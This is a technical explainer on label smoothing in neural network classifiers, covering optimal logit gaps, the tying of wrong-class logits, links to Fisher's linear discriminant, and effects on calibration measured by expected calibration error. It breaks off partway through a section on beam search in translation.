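# Label smoothing and its effect on the confidence and features of neural networks

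## Hard labels, smoothed labels and the parts of a classifier

Label smoothing is a technique for training neural networks that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. Such a network might identify the kind of object in a photograph or choose the next word of a translation from a vocabulary. An ordinary training label gives probability 1 to the correct class and 0 to every other. Label smoothing takes a small share of that probability, usually a tenth, and spreads it evenly over all the classes. It takes about one line of code, often raises accuracy a little, and makes networks less overconfident. Engineers have used it widely since a team mostly at Google proposed it in 2015. It also has unintended effects, including changes in how well a network's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones and in how much information its internal activations retain about each input.

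### From input to probability

A classifier has two stages. In the first, many layers turn the input into a list of numbers, often a few hundred or a few thousand of them. These are the features, the activations of the penultimate layer. The second stage is a single linear layer, which holds one weight vector for each class, the class template. Write $h$ for the features of an input and $w_k$ for the template of class $k$. The layer multiplies the two entry by entry, sums the products and adds a constant:

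$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

The result, $z_k$, is the logit of class $k$, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative.

A logit is also, roughly, a measure of distance, as Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, point out. The squared distance between the features and a template expands to

$$\|h - w_k\|^2 = h \cdot h - 2\,h \cdot w_k + w_k \cdot w_k$$

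The first term is the same for every class, and the last is usually about the same, so the classes differ mainly in the middle term. A high logit therefore means that the features lie close to that class's template.

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

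The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves every probability unchanged. The largest probability is the network's confidence in its answer.

The usual measure of how bad a classifier's answer is during training is the cross-entropy loss, $-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability the network gives class $k$ and $q_k$ is the target probability. A hard target (also called one-hot) puts probability 1 on the labelled class $y$ and 0 elsewhere, which reduces the sum to $-\log p_y$. Gradient descent lowers the loss by changing the weights in small steps. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $p_k - q_k$.

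### Why a hard target is out of reach

A softmax output is always less than 1 because the exponentials of the other logits are positive. Suppose there are ten classes and the nine wrong logits are all 0. The network's answer is correct once the right logit rises above 0, but a right logit of 5 gives a probability of 0.943 and a loss of 0.059. A logit of 10 gives 0.9996 and 0.0004, and at 20 the loss is still about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Widening the gap between the right logit and the others always lowers the loss further, so the gradient is not zero at any finite set of logits.

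Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, analyzed gradient descent for linear classifiers on data that some set of templates classifies perfectly. For almost all such datasets, with a small enough step size, the templates grow without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Their direction converges very slowly to the one that separates the classes by the widest margin. The training loss falls much faster, in proportion to one over the number of steps.

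They also trained a convolutional network, the standard design for images, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Values from that run:

| Epoch (pass through the data) | 50 | 400 | 2000 | 4000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of last-layer weights (norm) | 13.6 | 20.3 | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% | 0% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 1.18 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.92% | 8.9% |

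Between epochs 2000 and 4000 the network made no mistakes on the training images, but its weights kept growing. On validation images, which the network never trained on, the error rate fell from 12.4 to 8.9 percent over the whole run while the loss more than doubled. The loss rose because larger weights widen all the gaps between logits, so the network makes each remaining mistake with more confidence, and each one adds more to the loss. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes a similar drift, in which longer training makes a network overfit the log-likelihood.

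The theorem covers deep networks only in special cases, such as the last layer once the features have stopped changing. The CIFAR-10 run also used no explicit regularization. Most practical training adds weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which stops the growth at some finite size. Even then, hard targets pull the network toward wider gaps than it needs to classify its training data correctly.

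### The smoothed target

Label smoothing replaces the hard target with a mixture of that target and the uniform distribution over all $K$ classes:

$$\text{target}_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest, and $\alpha$ is the smoothing coefficient, the share of the target that comes from the uniform distribution. Many papers write it as ε or δ. For $K = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the labelled class gets $0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91$ and each of the other nine gets 0.01. The labelled class gets slightly more than 0.9 because the uniform distribution includes it too. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs used in much of this work, the values are 0.9001 and 0.0001.

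A network can match these targets exactly with finite logits. In the ten-class case, the loss is lowest when the logit of the labelled class is about 4.5 above each of the others. If the network gives the labelled class a probability above 0.91, the slope $p_k - \text{target}_k$ for that class becomes positive and gradient descent lowers its logit.

Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) proposed label smoothing in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, a paper mostly about reducing the computation that image networks need. They described the method in two equivalent ways. The first is label noise, which replaces the true label with a random class with probability $\alpha$ and averages over all the draws. The second splits the loss into the ordinary cross-entropy, with weight $1-\alpha$, and a cross-entropy that is lowest when the network spreads its probability evenly,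 with weight $\alpha$. The label-noise description makes the target look odd, because $\alpha = 0.1$ would mean that a tenth of the photographs carry a random label, which is implausible.

Szegedy and colleagues had two worries about hard targets. The first was overfitting, since a network that learns to give full probability to the label of every training example is not guaranteed to generalize. The second was that the network would become less adaptable. Hard targets encourage a large gap between the top logit and the others, but the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit always lies between −1 and 1, so a network with very wide gaps needs many steps to undo a confident mistake. In their words, "the model becomes too confident about its predictions". They accepted that smoothing works against maximizing the probability of the training labels.

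Two years later, Soudry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run supported only part of the first worry. The network overfit as measured by validation loss, but its accuracy on new images kept improving as its weights grew. This gives some reason to expect smoothing to improve a network's probabilities more than its error rate.

The 2015 results fit this expectation. Szegedy and colleagues trained the Inception-v2 network on ImageNet and tested it on 48,238 validation images. With label smoothing at $\alpha = 0.1$, top-1 error, the share of images on which the network's first choice is wrong, fell from 23.1 to 22.8 percent, a difference of about 145 images. Top-5 error, the share on which the right class is missing from its five best guesses, fell from 6.3 to 6.1 percent. In the same series of experiments, replacing the network's first large filter with three small ones cut top-1 error by 1.2 points.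 The table lists only one figure for each configuration, so it doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

Müller and colleagues later compared $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ on three pairs of network and dataset, and smoothing did not reliably improve accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small pictures, accuracy rose from 72.1 to 72.7 percent, with a spread of ±0.3. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 86.8 to 86.7 percent, and on ImageNet a newer Inception network scored 80.9 percent with both settings.

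### Speech, translation and the standard recipe

In speech recognition the gains were much larger. Chorowski and Jaitly (2016), in *Towards better decoding and language model integration in sequence to sequence models*, built a system that writes out a recording one character at a time. They found that it put nearly all its probability on a single character at each step, so it could not offer sensible alternatives, such as a homophone. The deeper layers also received little training signal, because the slope $p_k - q_k$ is close to zero whenever the prediction is correct and confident. On recordings of read *Wall Street Journal* text, smoothing cut the word error rate from 14.2 to 10.6 percent, and from 8.9 to 6.7 percent when a separate language model helped choose between transcripts.

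Neither of these results used uniform smoothing. The 10.6 came from unigram smoothing, which divides the spare probability according to how common each character is. For the 6.7, Chorowski and Jaitly gave the spare probability to the characters next to the correct one in the transcript. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017) reports 11.3 percent with uniform smoothing and 11.0 with unigram on the same task, against the same baseline of 14.2. The uniform figure is an average over only two runs and the unigram figure has a standard deviation of 0.35, so the choice between them matters far less than whether to smooth.

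*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, applied label smoothing to English-to-German translation. Smoothing slightly improved the base model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation (higher is better), but worsened its perplexity, which falls as the model gives more probability to the correct next word piece. Without smoothing, BLEU was 25.3 and perplexity was 4.67. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the base model's standard setting, they were 25.8 and 4.92, and with $\alpha = 0.2$ they were 25.7 and 5.47.

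The value 0.1 has since become a convention, at least for images. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, write that smoothing is so common on ImageNet that people often apply it by default and don't mention it in the paper. Recipes from 2026 still include smoothing. *Representative Attention For Vision Transformers* (2026) and *ITNet* (2026) both train for 300 epochs on ImageNet with $\alpha = 0.1$, and *Group-Shared Low-Rank Approximation for Mobile-Efficient Pointwise Convolutions in Large-Kernel CNNs* (2026) uses the same value for a convolutional network. *Masked Swingers* (2026) applies smoothing when fine-tuning on ImageNet a network pretrained without labels. The recipe in *Vision Non-Causal Trapezoidal Mamba* (2026), for a newer family of sequence models adapted to images, lists label smoothing without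 a value.

The five recipes are a small sample, but they cover quite different network designs, and much of their agreement seems to come from habit. *ITNet* follows "standard large-scale training practices", with settings chosen for a fair comparison with earlier work. *Masked Swingers* tests four learning rates per model but keeps the smoothing at 0.1. All five recipes also include Mixup and CutMix, which blend two training images and blend their labels to match, so the targets would be soft even with $\alpha$ at zero. Xia and colleagues left both out of their experiments for this reason. The 2026 recipes are therefore good evidence that people still use label smoothing, but very weak evidence of what it contributes.

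### Temperature

There is another way to soften a network's probabilities, which leaves the training alone. Divide every logit by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Ordinary softmax has $T = 1$. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 then give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At $T = 2$ the same logits give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and at $T = 0.5$ the first class gets 0.98. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the classes, so the predicted class stays the same. Doubling all the logits has the same effect as halving the temperature, so the growing weights in the CIFAR-10 run acted much like a slowly falling temperature. Temperature scaling, the method in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, reverses this after training by choosing the single value of $T$ that best fits the probabilities to held-out data.

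Label smoothing can improve a network's top prediction, which temperature cannot change. When Chorowski and Jaitly raised the temperature of their unsmoothed speech network, a search that weighs several candidates at once produced better transcripts, but the network's top prediction for each character stayed the same. Training with smoothed labels improved those predictions, lowering the word error rate by nearly 3 points even without the search.

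A high temperature also brings out differences among the wrong answers. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) give the example of a photograph of a BMW. A good network gives "garbage truck" a very low probability, but one far higher than it gives "carrot". They also describe a handwritten 2 to which the network assigns a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7. Both probabilities are too small to affect the loss noticeably at $T = 1$. At $T = 20$, a setting they used on handwritten digits, the 3 would receive about half as much probability as the 2, and the 7 about a third as much.

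### What the new targets leave open

In the ten-class case, a network that matched its smoothed targets perfectly would assign 91 percent probability to the labelled class for every training example, whether easy or blurred. How close this is to its accuracy on new inputs depends on the task and on $\alpha$. Even if average confidence matched accuracy, smoothing could lower confidence more on correct answers than on mistakes, which would make confidence a worse guide to which answers to trust.

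Since logits measure closeness to templates, training on a target that gives every wrong class the same probability pushes the features to lie equally far from every wrong template. The features of the BMW would then be as far from the garbage truck template as from the carrot template. A network that meets this target may not be able to keep the BMW's resemblance to the truck anywhere in its features, and a user who wants only the label might not notice the loss.

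## What the smoothed loss asks of the logits

For a single training example, a smoothed target determines the best logits up to a constant added to all of them, which does not change the softmax. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is $p_k - \text{target}_k$, so all the slopes are zero only when the network's probabilities equal the target.

### The best logits for one example

Under the softmax, the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. At the optimum the labelled class $y$ has probability $1-\alpha+\alpha/K$ and every other class has $\alpha/K$. The logit of the labelled class therefore exceeds each of the others by

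$$z_y - z_k = \log\frac{1-\alpha+\alpha/K}{\alpha/K} = \log\left(1+\frac{K(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\right)$$

With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the expression in brackets is $1 + 10 \times 0.9 / 0.1 = 91$, and the gap is log 91, or 4.51. With 1,000 classes, the gap is log 9,001, or about 9.1. The gap grows with the number of classes because the same tenth of the probability is divided among more of them, so each gets less.

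The loss at this point equals the entropy of the smoothed target, $-\sum_k \text{target}_k \log \text{target}_k$, which is the lowest value it can reach. For ten classes that is 0.50 nats (using natural logarithms), of which 0.41 comes from the nine wrong classes. A network whose training loss flattens out at 0.5 may therefore fit its targets perfectly, and training losses from runs with different values of $\alpha$ are a poor guide to which run fits better.

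| $\alpha$ | Gap, 10 classes | Lowest loss, 10 classes | Gap, 1,000 classes | Lowest loss, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.25 | 0.28 | 9.85 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 4.51 | 0.50 | 9.11 | 1.01 |
| 0.2 | 3.71 | 0.87 | 8.29 | 1.88 |

Doubling $\alpha$ narrows the gap by only about 0.8, because the gap depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks*, checked whether a trained network ends up near the predicted gap. They trained the same 50-layer convolutional network on ImageNet with and without smoothing. For each validation image, they subtracted the average of the other 999 logits from the largest one. With smoothing at 0.1, the differences centered on the predicted 9.1 and had fewer extreme values than without smoothing. So the gap carries over to images outside the training set.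 Because they averaged the other 999 logits, this doesn't test whether those logits are equal. They also used the largest logit even when it belonged to the wrong class.

Tong He and colleagues used a slightly different target, which gives the labelled class exactly $1-\alpha$ and divides $\alpha$ equally among the other $K-1$ classes. With 1,000 classes, the two versions have almost the same optimal logit gap. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the gap for their version is log 81, or about 4.39.

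### Why the wrong classes must tie

The optimum gives every wrong class the same logit. This holds even if the labelled class has some other probability than the ideal one, as Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, show with Jensen's inequality. For a concave function such as the logarithm, the inequality says that the average of the logs is never greater than the log of the average. The wrong classes share a total probability of $1-p_y$, so

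$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq y}\log p_k \;\le\; \log\frac{1-p_y}{K-1}$$

and the two sides are equal only if all the wrong classes have the same probability. The smoothed loss contains the sum on the left with a negative sign, multiplied by a positive constant. Whatever the value of $p_y$, an even split of the remainder gives the lowest loss.

Suppose there are ten classes and the network assigns probability 0.91 to the correct class for a photograph of a BMW. If the other nine classes get 0.01 each, the smoothed loss is at its minimum, 0.500. If garbage truck gets 0.05 and the remaining eight get 0.005 each, the smoothed loss is 0.540. With a hard target, the loss is $-\log 0.91 = 0.094$ in both cases because it depends only on the probability of the labelled class.

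With a hard target, the slope of the loss with respect to a wrong class's logit equals that class's probability. Gradient descent therefore lowers the truck's logit ten times as fast as any of the other eight wrong logits, which reduces the difference between them. But all of these slopes shrink toward zero as the network becomes confident, and for a given probability of the correct class, the loss is the same however the rest is divided among the wrong classes.

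### Two ways to rewrite the loss

Szegedy and colleagues' split of the smoothed loss into two cross-entropies also has a form that makes the second part easier to interpret:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,H(y,p) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p) + \text{constant}$$

Here $H(y,p)$ is the cross-entropy with the hard target and $u$ is the uniform distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(u\|p) = \sum_k u_k\log(u_k/p_k)$, measures how far the network's probabilities are from uniform. It is zero when they are uniform and grows without limit if the probability of any class approaches zero. Xia and colleagues describe the loss as reduced supervision from the data combined with a regularization term. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the labels have nine-tenths of their usual weight, and the remaining tenth goes to the divergence term, which pulls every example's prediction toward the same uniform distribution.

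When the label itself is uncertain, the smoothed loss is lowest at the prediction $(1-\alpha)\bar\pi + \alpha u$, where $\bar\pi$ gives the true class probabilities for the input and $u$ is the uniform distribution. Suppose there are ten classes, $\alpha = 0.1$, and photographs of a certain blurry kind show a wolf 70 percent of the time and a husky 30 percent. The best prediction is then 0.64 for the wolf, 0.28 for the husky and 0.01 for each of the other eight classes. The wrong logits have to be equal only when the input has one fixed label. Smoothing preserves a resemblance between classes in the predicted probabilities when similar inputs carry different labels and the network cannot tell them apart. A large network can often fit each training image separately, though, and then the optimum for a single label applies.

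The other rewriting works directly on the logits. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, write the smoothed loss as the full hard-target loss plus an extra term:

$$L = H(y,p) + \alpha\,\big[H(u,p) - H(y,p)\big]$$

The log-probability of class $k$ is $z_k - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Write $S$ for the second part, which is the same for every class. Then $H(y,p) = S - z_y$ and $H(u,p) = S - \bar z$, where $\bar z$ is the mean of all $K$ logits. Subtracting one from the other removes $S$, and what is left is very simple:

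$$L = H(y,p) + \alpha\,(z_y - \bar z)$$

The smoothed loss is therefore the ordinary loss plus a penalty proportional to the difference between the labelled class's logit and the average logit. If the wrong logits are all equal, each unit added to the gap between the labelled logit and the wrong ones increases the penalty by $\alpha(K-1)/K$, or 0.09 for ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$. This increase is the same at any gap, while the ordinary loss falls by less with each unit. Widening the gap from 4.51 to 10 reduces the ordinary loss from 0.09 to 0.0004 but raises the penalty from 0.41 to 0.90. The penalty applies to the labelled class even when another logit is larger. For such mistakes, Zhou and colleagues divide the penalty into two parts and blame one of them for making errors more confident.

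The same algebra applies to images made with Mixup or CutMix, the blending methods in the 2026 recipes. For a blend with share $\lambda$ of one class and $1-\lambda$ of another, the extra term becomes $\alpha(\lambda z_1 + (1-\lambda) z_2 - \bar z)$. Blended labels still give probability 0 to every class outside the blend, so without smoothing the loss keeps falling as the logits of those classes drop further below the other two. Smoothing makes the gap that minimizes the loss finite, so it changes the target even in recipes that mix labels.

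### The pull on each logit

The gradient of the smoothed loss for a single example is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = (p_y - 1) + \alpha\left(1-\frac1K\right), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \frac{\alpha}{K}\quad (k\neq y)$$

The gradient for the labelled class's logit has a hard-target part, $p_y - 1$, which is negative and raises the logit, and a smoothing part, which is positive and lowers it. Xia and colleagues call the smoothing part the suppression gradient and write it for every class as $\alpha(\bar\pi_k - 1/K)$, which depends on the label but not on the network's prediction.

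For ten classes and $\alpha=0.1$, smoothing lowers the labelled logit with a constant strength of 0.09 and raises each wrong logit with a strength of 0.01. The hard-target part of the loss raises the labelled logit with a strength of 0.9 at the start of training, when all the probabilities are about 0.1, and weakens as the network learns. The two balance when the labelled logit is 4.51 above the others, where the hard-target part has fallen to 0.09. At a gap of 10, the hard-target part is only 0.0004, and smoothing is more than 200 times as strong.

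In the BMW example, the slope of the loss is 0.04 for the truck's logit and −0.005 for each of the other eight wrong logits. The truck's logit therefore falls and the other eight rise until all nine are equal.

The slope of the loss with respect to the labelled logit ranges from −0.91, when the network gives the correct class a probability near 0, to 0.09, when that probability is near 1. The loss therefore pushes the logit up about ten times as strongly on examples far short of the target gap as it pulls the logit down on examples far beyond that gap.

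### One set of weights for all the examples

So far we have assumed that each example's logits can move freely. In a real classifier the same weights produce the logits of every example, so a change that moves one example's logits toward their target may move another's away. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) analyzes this constraint in the simplest case, a linear classifier with fixed inputs.

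Their basic model has two classes and a single weight vector $w$. The score of an input $x$ is $z = w\cdot x$, and its sign decides the class. If the scores of one class are multiplied by −1, a positive $z$ always means a correct answer. The loss for each example is

$$\ell(z) = (1-\alpha)\log(1+e^{-z}) + \alpha f(z)$$

where the first part is the ordinary cross-entropy and $f$ is any convex (bowl-shaped) function that treats positive and negative scores alike. Label smoothing is one member of this family. Here $z$ plays the part of the gap between two logits, so the earlier formula with $K=2$ gives its best value under smoothing. For $\alpha=0.1$ that value, $z^*$, is log 19, or 2.94.

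Giving every example a score of exactly $z^*$ means solving one equation per example for the entries of $w$. With more examples than inputs, there is usually no exact solution. Training then finds a $w$ that puts the scores as close together as possible around $z^*$. Beck and colleagues call this logit clustering.

Training without the penalty approaches the widest margin instead, and Soudry and colleagues explain why in their proof. As the scores grow, the loss of each example shrinks exponentially, until the few examples with the smallest scores contribute almost all of the gradient. These examples are the nearest to the boundary, and they determine the final direction. Under logit clustering, even easy examples matter, because a score above $z^*$ also adds to the loss.

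### Fisher's linear discriminant

Clustering is related to a much older method, which the statistician Ronald Fisher described in 1936. It combines several measurements into one score that separates two groups as well as possible. The score is a weighted sum, and Fisher chose the weights to make the distance between the groups' average scores as large as possible relative to the spread of scores within each group.

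For example, suppose one group averages 1 on each of two measurements and the other group averages −1 on each. Within each group, the measurements are independent, and the first has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 4.

| Weights on the two measurements | Average score of the first group | Spread (standard deviation) | Average ÷ spread | Accuracy if the noise is Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
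| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 84% |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2.24 | 0.89 | 81% |
| 1 and 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 87% |

The noisier measurement is still useful, but it gets only a quarter of the weight. In general, Fisher's weights point in the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, where $\mu$ is the average of the inputs after the sign change for one class, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each input varies within a class and how the inputs vary together. Multiplying by the inverse of $\Sigma$ divides each input by its variance and corrects for correlations. If both classes are Gaussian, equally common and have the same covariance, no classifier is more accurate on average than this one.

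Beck and colleagues prove that logit clustering leads to the same direction under either of two conditions. Their proof relies on the ratio $r$ of the spread of the scores to their mean. Doubling the weights doubles both the spread and the mean, so $r$ depends on the direction of $w$ but not its length.

One condition is that the data are Gaussian. The scores are then Gaussian too, so their mean and spread determine the average loss. For any fixed mean, a wider spread raises the average of a convex loss. The best direction is therefore the one with the smallest spread relative to the mean, $r$, which is also the direction that maximizes Fisher's criterion. The proof works for any convex loss with a single finite minimum, including the label smoothing loss.

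The other condition is that the loss is quadratic, $(z-z^*)^2$, in which case the data can have any distribution as long as there are more examples than inputs. A quadratic loss depends only on the mean and spread of the scores, so the same argument applies. For the best length of $w$, the mean score is $z^*/(1+r^2)$, which is below the target. In the example with two measurements, $r^2$ is 0.8 and the mean score would be 56 percent of $z^*$. A longer $w$ would bring the mean closer to the target but also spread the scores out.

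If the direction is the same for every $\alpha$ above zero, $\alpha$ affects only the length of the weights. Length changes the classifier's confidence but not which side of the boundary an input falls on, so accuracy should jump when $\alpha$ rises above zero and then stay flat. Beck and colleagues tested this on 1,500 artificial examples with 1,000 features each, using noise from distributions that produce more extreme values than a Gaussian. The direction changed abruptly between $\alpha=0$ and small positive values, then stayed roughly constant, especially when the noise was close to Gaussian. The length of the weights depended clearly on $\alpha$ throughout.

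In separate simulations, the training scores clustered more tightly than the scores of new examples. With many inputs, the classifier can pull its training scores together by using chance patterns in the noise that are absent from new data.

### How many examples a classifier needs

The clearest benefit appears in an idealized problem where one direction in the input space carries the label without noise and every other direction is pure noise. Let $d$ be the number of inputs and $N$ the number of training examples. When both are large and $d/N$ is above 1/2, it is almost always possible to separate random points by label, whatever the labels are. A classifier can then fit its training data partly through the noise, which makes it less accurate on new data. The point at which this begins is called the interpolation threshold.

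With a convex penalty on the logits, the threshold moves to $d/N = 1$. A weight vector that uses only the noiseless direction can give every training example a score of $z^*$, which minimizes the loss. When there are more examples than input dimensions, no other weight vector does this, so training ends there and the classifier makes no mistakes on new data. Above $d/N = 1$, many weight vectors give every example that score, and most of them use the noise. With 2,000 examples, the number in most of the paper's simulations, a classifier without the penalty begins to fail at 1,000 input dimensions and one with the penalty at 2,000.

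The result gives the endpoint of training but not the time needed to reach it. With 1,400 inputs and 2,000 examples, the simulated classifier first overfitted, moving toward the wide-margin solution, and became accurate on new data only much later. This delay, known as grokking, grew without limit as $\alpha$ approached zero, so a very weak penalty helps only if training is very long.

The penalty can lower accuracy when the signal is noisy, as real signals are. In simulations with $d/N=0.7$, accuracy with the penalty did not depend on the amount of noise in the uninformative inputs, because if that noise doubles, halving the weights on those inputs gives the same scores. Without the penalty, accuracy was higher when this noise was small but fell toward 50 percent as it grew. Whether smoothing improves accuracy in this model therefore depends on whether the noise in the signal or the noise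 in the uninformative inputs dominates.

Weight decay did not have the same effects. Beck and colleagues found that it did not shift the threshold and that accuracy still depended on the amount of noise in the uninformative inputs. A penalty on the length of $w$ does not set a target score for any example. This fits an earlier result that Soudry and colleagues cite, in which the solution with weight decay approaches the wide-margin separator as the decay gets weaker. The simulation itself is weaker evidence because it used a single strength of weight decay and 2,000 training steps, compared with 20,000 in the matching runs with a logit penalty.

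### Real features, and what the theory leaves out

Beck and colleagues also tested their predictions on real images. They froze an 18-layer convolutional network (ResNet-18) trained on ImageNet and used it to extract 512 features from each CIFAR-10 image. They then trained a linear classifier on the features of 1,000 images and tested it on 9,000 others. Accuracy rose sharply as $\alpha$ increased from zero and then leveled off, as predicted. At small values of $\alpha$ it fell short of the plateau, which they attribute to the features not being Gaussian.

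In a further test, stretching the part of each feature vector that doesn't help tell the class averages apart made the classifier without the penalty much less accurate, while the one with the penalty was more robust. Both results support the theory, but only qualitatively, and they come from one network and one dataset.

The test is also close to the conditions in which the theory predicts the largest benefit, with 512 features for 1,000 examples, a ratio of 0.51. An ImageNet classifier with 2,048 features and 1.3 million training images has a ratio below 0.002, far under either threshold. The shift in the threshold from 1/2 to 1 is therefore unlikely to explain the small gains in accuracy on ImageNet, at least if one considers only the last layer.

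Most of the experiments, including the one on real images, used the penalty $f(z)=z^2$ instead of label smoothing. The two differ most for examples far from the target. The quadratic penalty pulls on a large score in proportion to its size, while the pull of smoothing levels off. In the two-class case with $\alpha=0.1$, the slope of the smoothed loss runs from −0.95 for very low scores to 0.05 for very high ones, so smoothing pushes low scores up as much as 19 times as hard as it pulls high ones down. Near $z^*$ any smooth loss is roughly quadratic, so the difference hardly matters if the scores cluster tightly there. If they don't, and the data aren't Gaussian, the proof no longer guarantees Fisher's direction.

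With more than two classes, each class has its own target logit vector, with one high value and $K-1$ equal low ones. These $K$ targets are the corners of a simplex and are all equally far apart. In a ten-class simulation, the logits clustered tightly around the corners with the quadratic penalty and spread out without it. Most of the two-class results carry over, including perfect accuracy for $d/N$ below 1 when the signal is noiseless.

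The largest limit of Beck and colleagues' analysis is that the inputs to the classifier never change. A linear model's logits keep some scatter around their targets because training can adjust only the weights. When the whole network trains, the earlier layers can also move each example's features, which can bring the logits much closer to their targets and draw the features into clusters. Beck and colleagues leave that case open.

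## Average confidence and calibration

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. Calibration describes only large groups of predictions, because a single answer is either right or wrong. It matters when people act on a network's confidence. For example, a clinic might send a scan to a radiologist whenever the network's confidence is below 90 percent, expecting no more than about one in ten of the remaining answers to be wrong. If the network is overconfident, more of them will be wrong.

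### Measuring the gap

To measure calibration, researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. A calibrated network's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident network's points lie below it.

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap, weighted by how many predictions fall in each bin:

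$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions, which fall into three bins:

| Predictions | Average confidence | Correct answers | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 45 | 90% | 5 |
| 30 | 75% | 18 | 60% | 15 |
| 20 | 55% | 8 | 40% | 15 |

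The ECE is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.2 × 15, or 10 percent. This network is overconfident in every bin, so its ECE equals the difference between its average confidence, 81 percent, and its accuracy, 71 percent. The ECE is never smaller than that difference, and it is larger when a network is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others.

Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, point out that errors in opposite directions can cancel in ECE. Suppose a network classifies 50 daylight photographs and 50 night photographs, all with 80 percent confidence, and gets all of the daylight ones right but only 30 of the night ones. Its accuracy on the hundred is 80 percent, so the gap is zero, although its confidence is too low for the daylight photographs and too high for the night ones. ECE can also be low when the confidence scores are useless. If the network in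 the table gave every answer 71 percent confidence, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

Binning also adds noise to the ECE. In a bin of 100 predictions with a true accuracy of 80 percent, the measured accuracy typically varies by about 4 points from sample to sample, so even a perfectly calibrated network gets an ECE above zero. The ECE also depends on the number of bins. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) lists several variants of the ECE, including one that gives more weight to large gaps and one that adapts the bins to the data.

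Two other common scores do not use bins. The negative log-likelihood is the ordinary hard-target loss, $-\log p_y$, averaged over held-out examples. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the network's probabilities and the hard target. Both depend on accuracy as well as calibration, and lower is better.

### The 2019 results

Müller and colleagues compared three treatments on three tasks: hard targets alone, hard targets followed by temperature scaling, and label smoothing alone. The ECE figures, in percent, with the fitted temperature or the smoothing coefficient in brackets, were:

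| Task | Hard targets | Hard targets, temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 15.0 | 2.1 (T = 1.9) | 2.4 (α = 0.05) |
| ImageNet | 7.1 | 2.2 (T = 1.4) | 3.5 (α = 0.1) |
| English-to-German translation | 5.6 | 1.8 (T = 1.13) | 1.9 (α = 0.1) |

Label smoothing removed about half of the calibration error on ImageNet, two-thirds on translation and five-sixths on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling did slightly better on translation and CIFAR-100 and clearly better on ImageNet, where Müller and colleagues say they did not tune $\alpha$ extensively. Temperature scaling is also quick and needs no retraining. The better argument for smoothing is therefore that it made a separate calibration step unnecessary.

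Label smoothing can work even though it sets the same target confidence for every training example, easy or hard, because the network's confidence can still vary on new images. On the CIFAR-100 training images, the features of each class formed a very tight cluster. On validation images, the same cluster spread out toward the other classes, and the confidence of the predictions varied accordingly.

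### The translation puzzle

Calibration can change the output of a translation network, although it does not change the predicted class in image classification. A beam search builds the translation using the network's probabilities for each next word piece. It keeps several partial translations at once, multiplies the probabilities along each one and discards those with the lowest products.

Suppose the search is choosing between two opening words, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The best continuation of A has probability 0.5 and the best continuation of B has probability 0.8, so B wins with 0.32 against 0.30. If the network is overconfident and gives A 0.9 and B 0.1, A wins with 0.45, because B can reach at most 0.1. One would therefore expect a better calibrated network to produce better translations.

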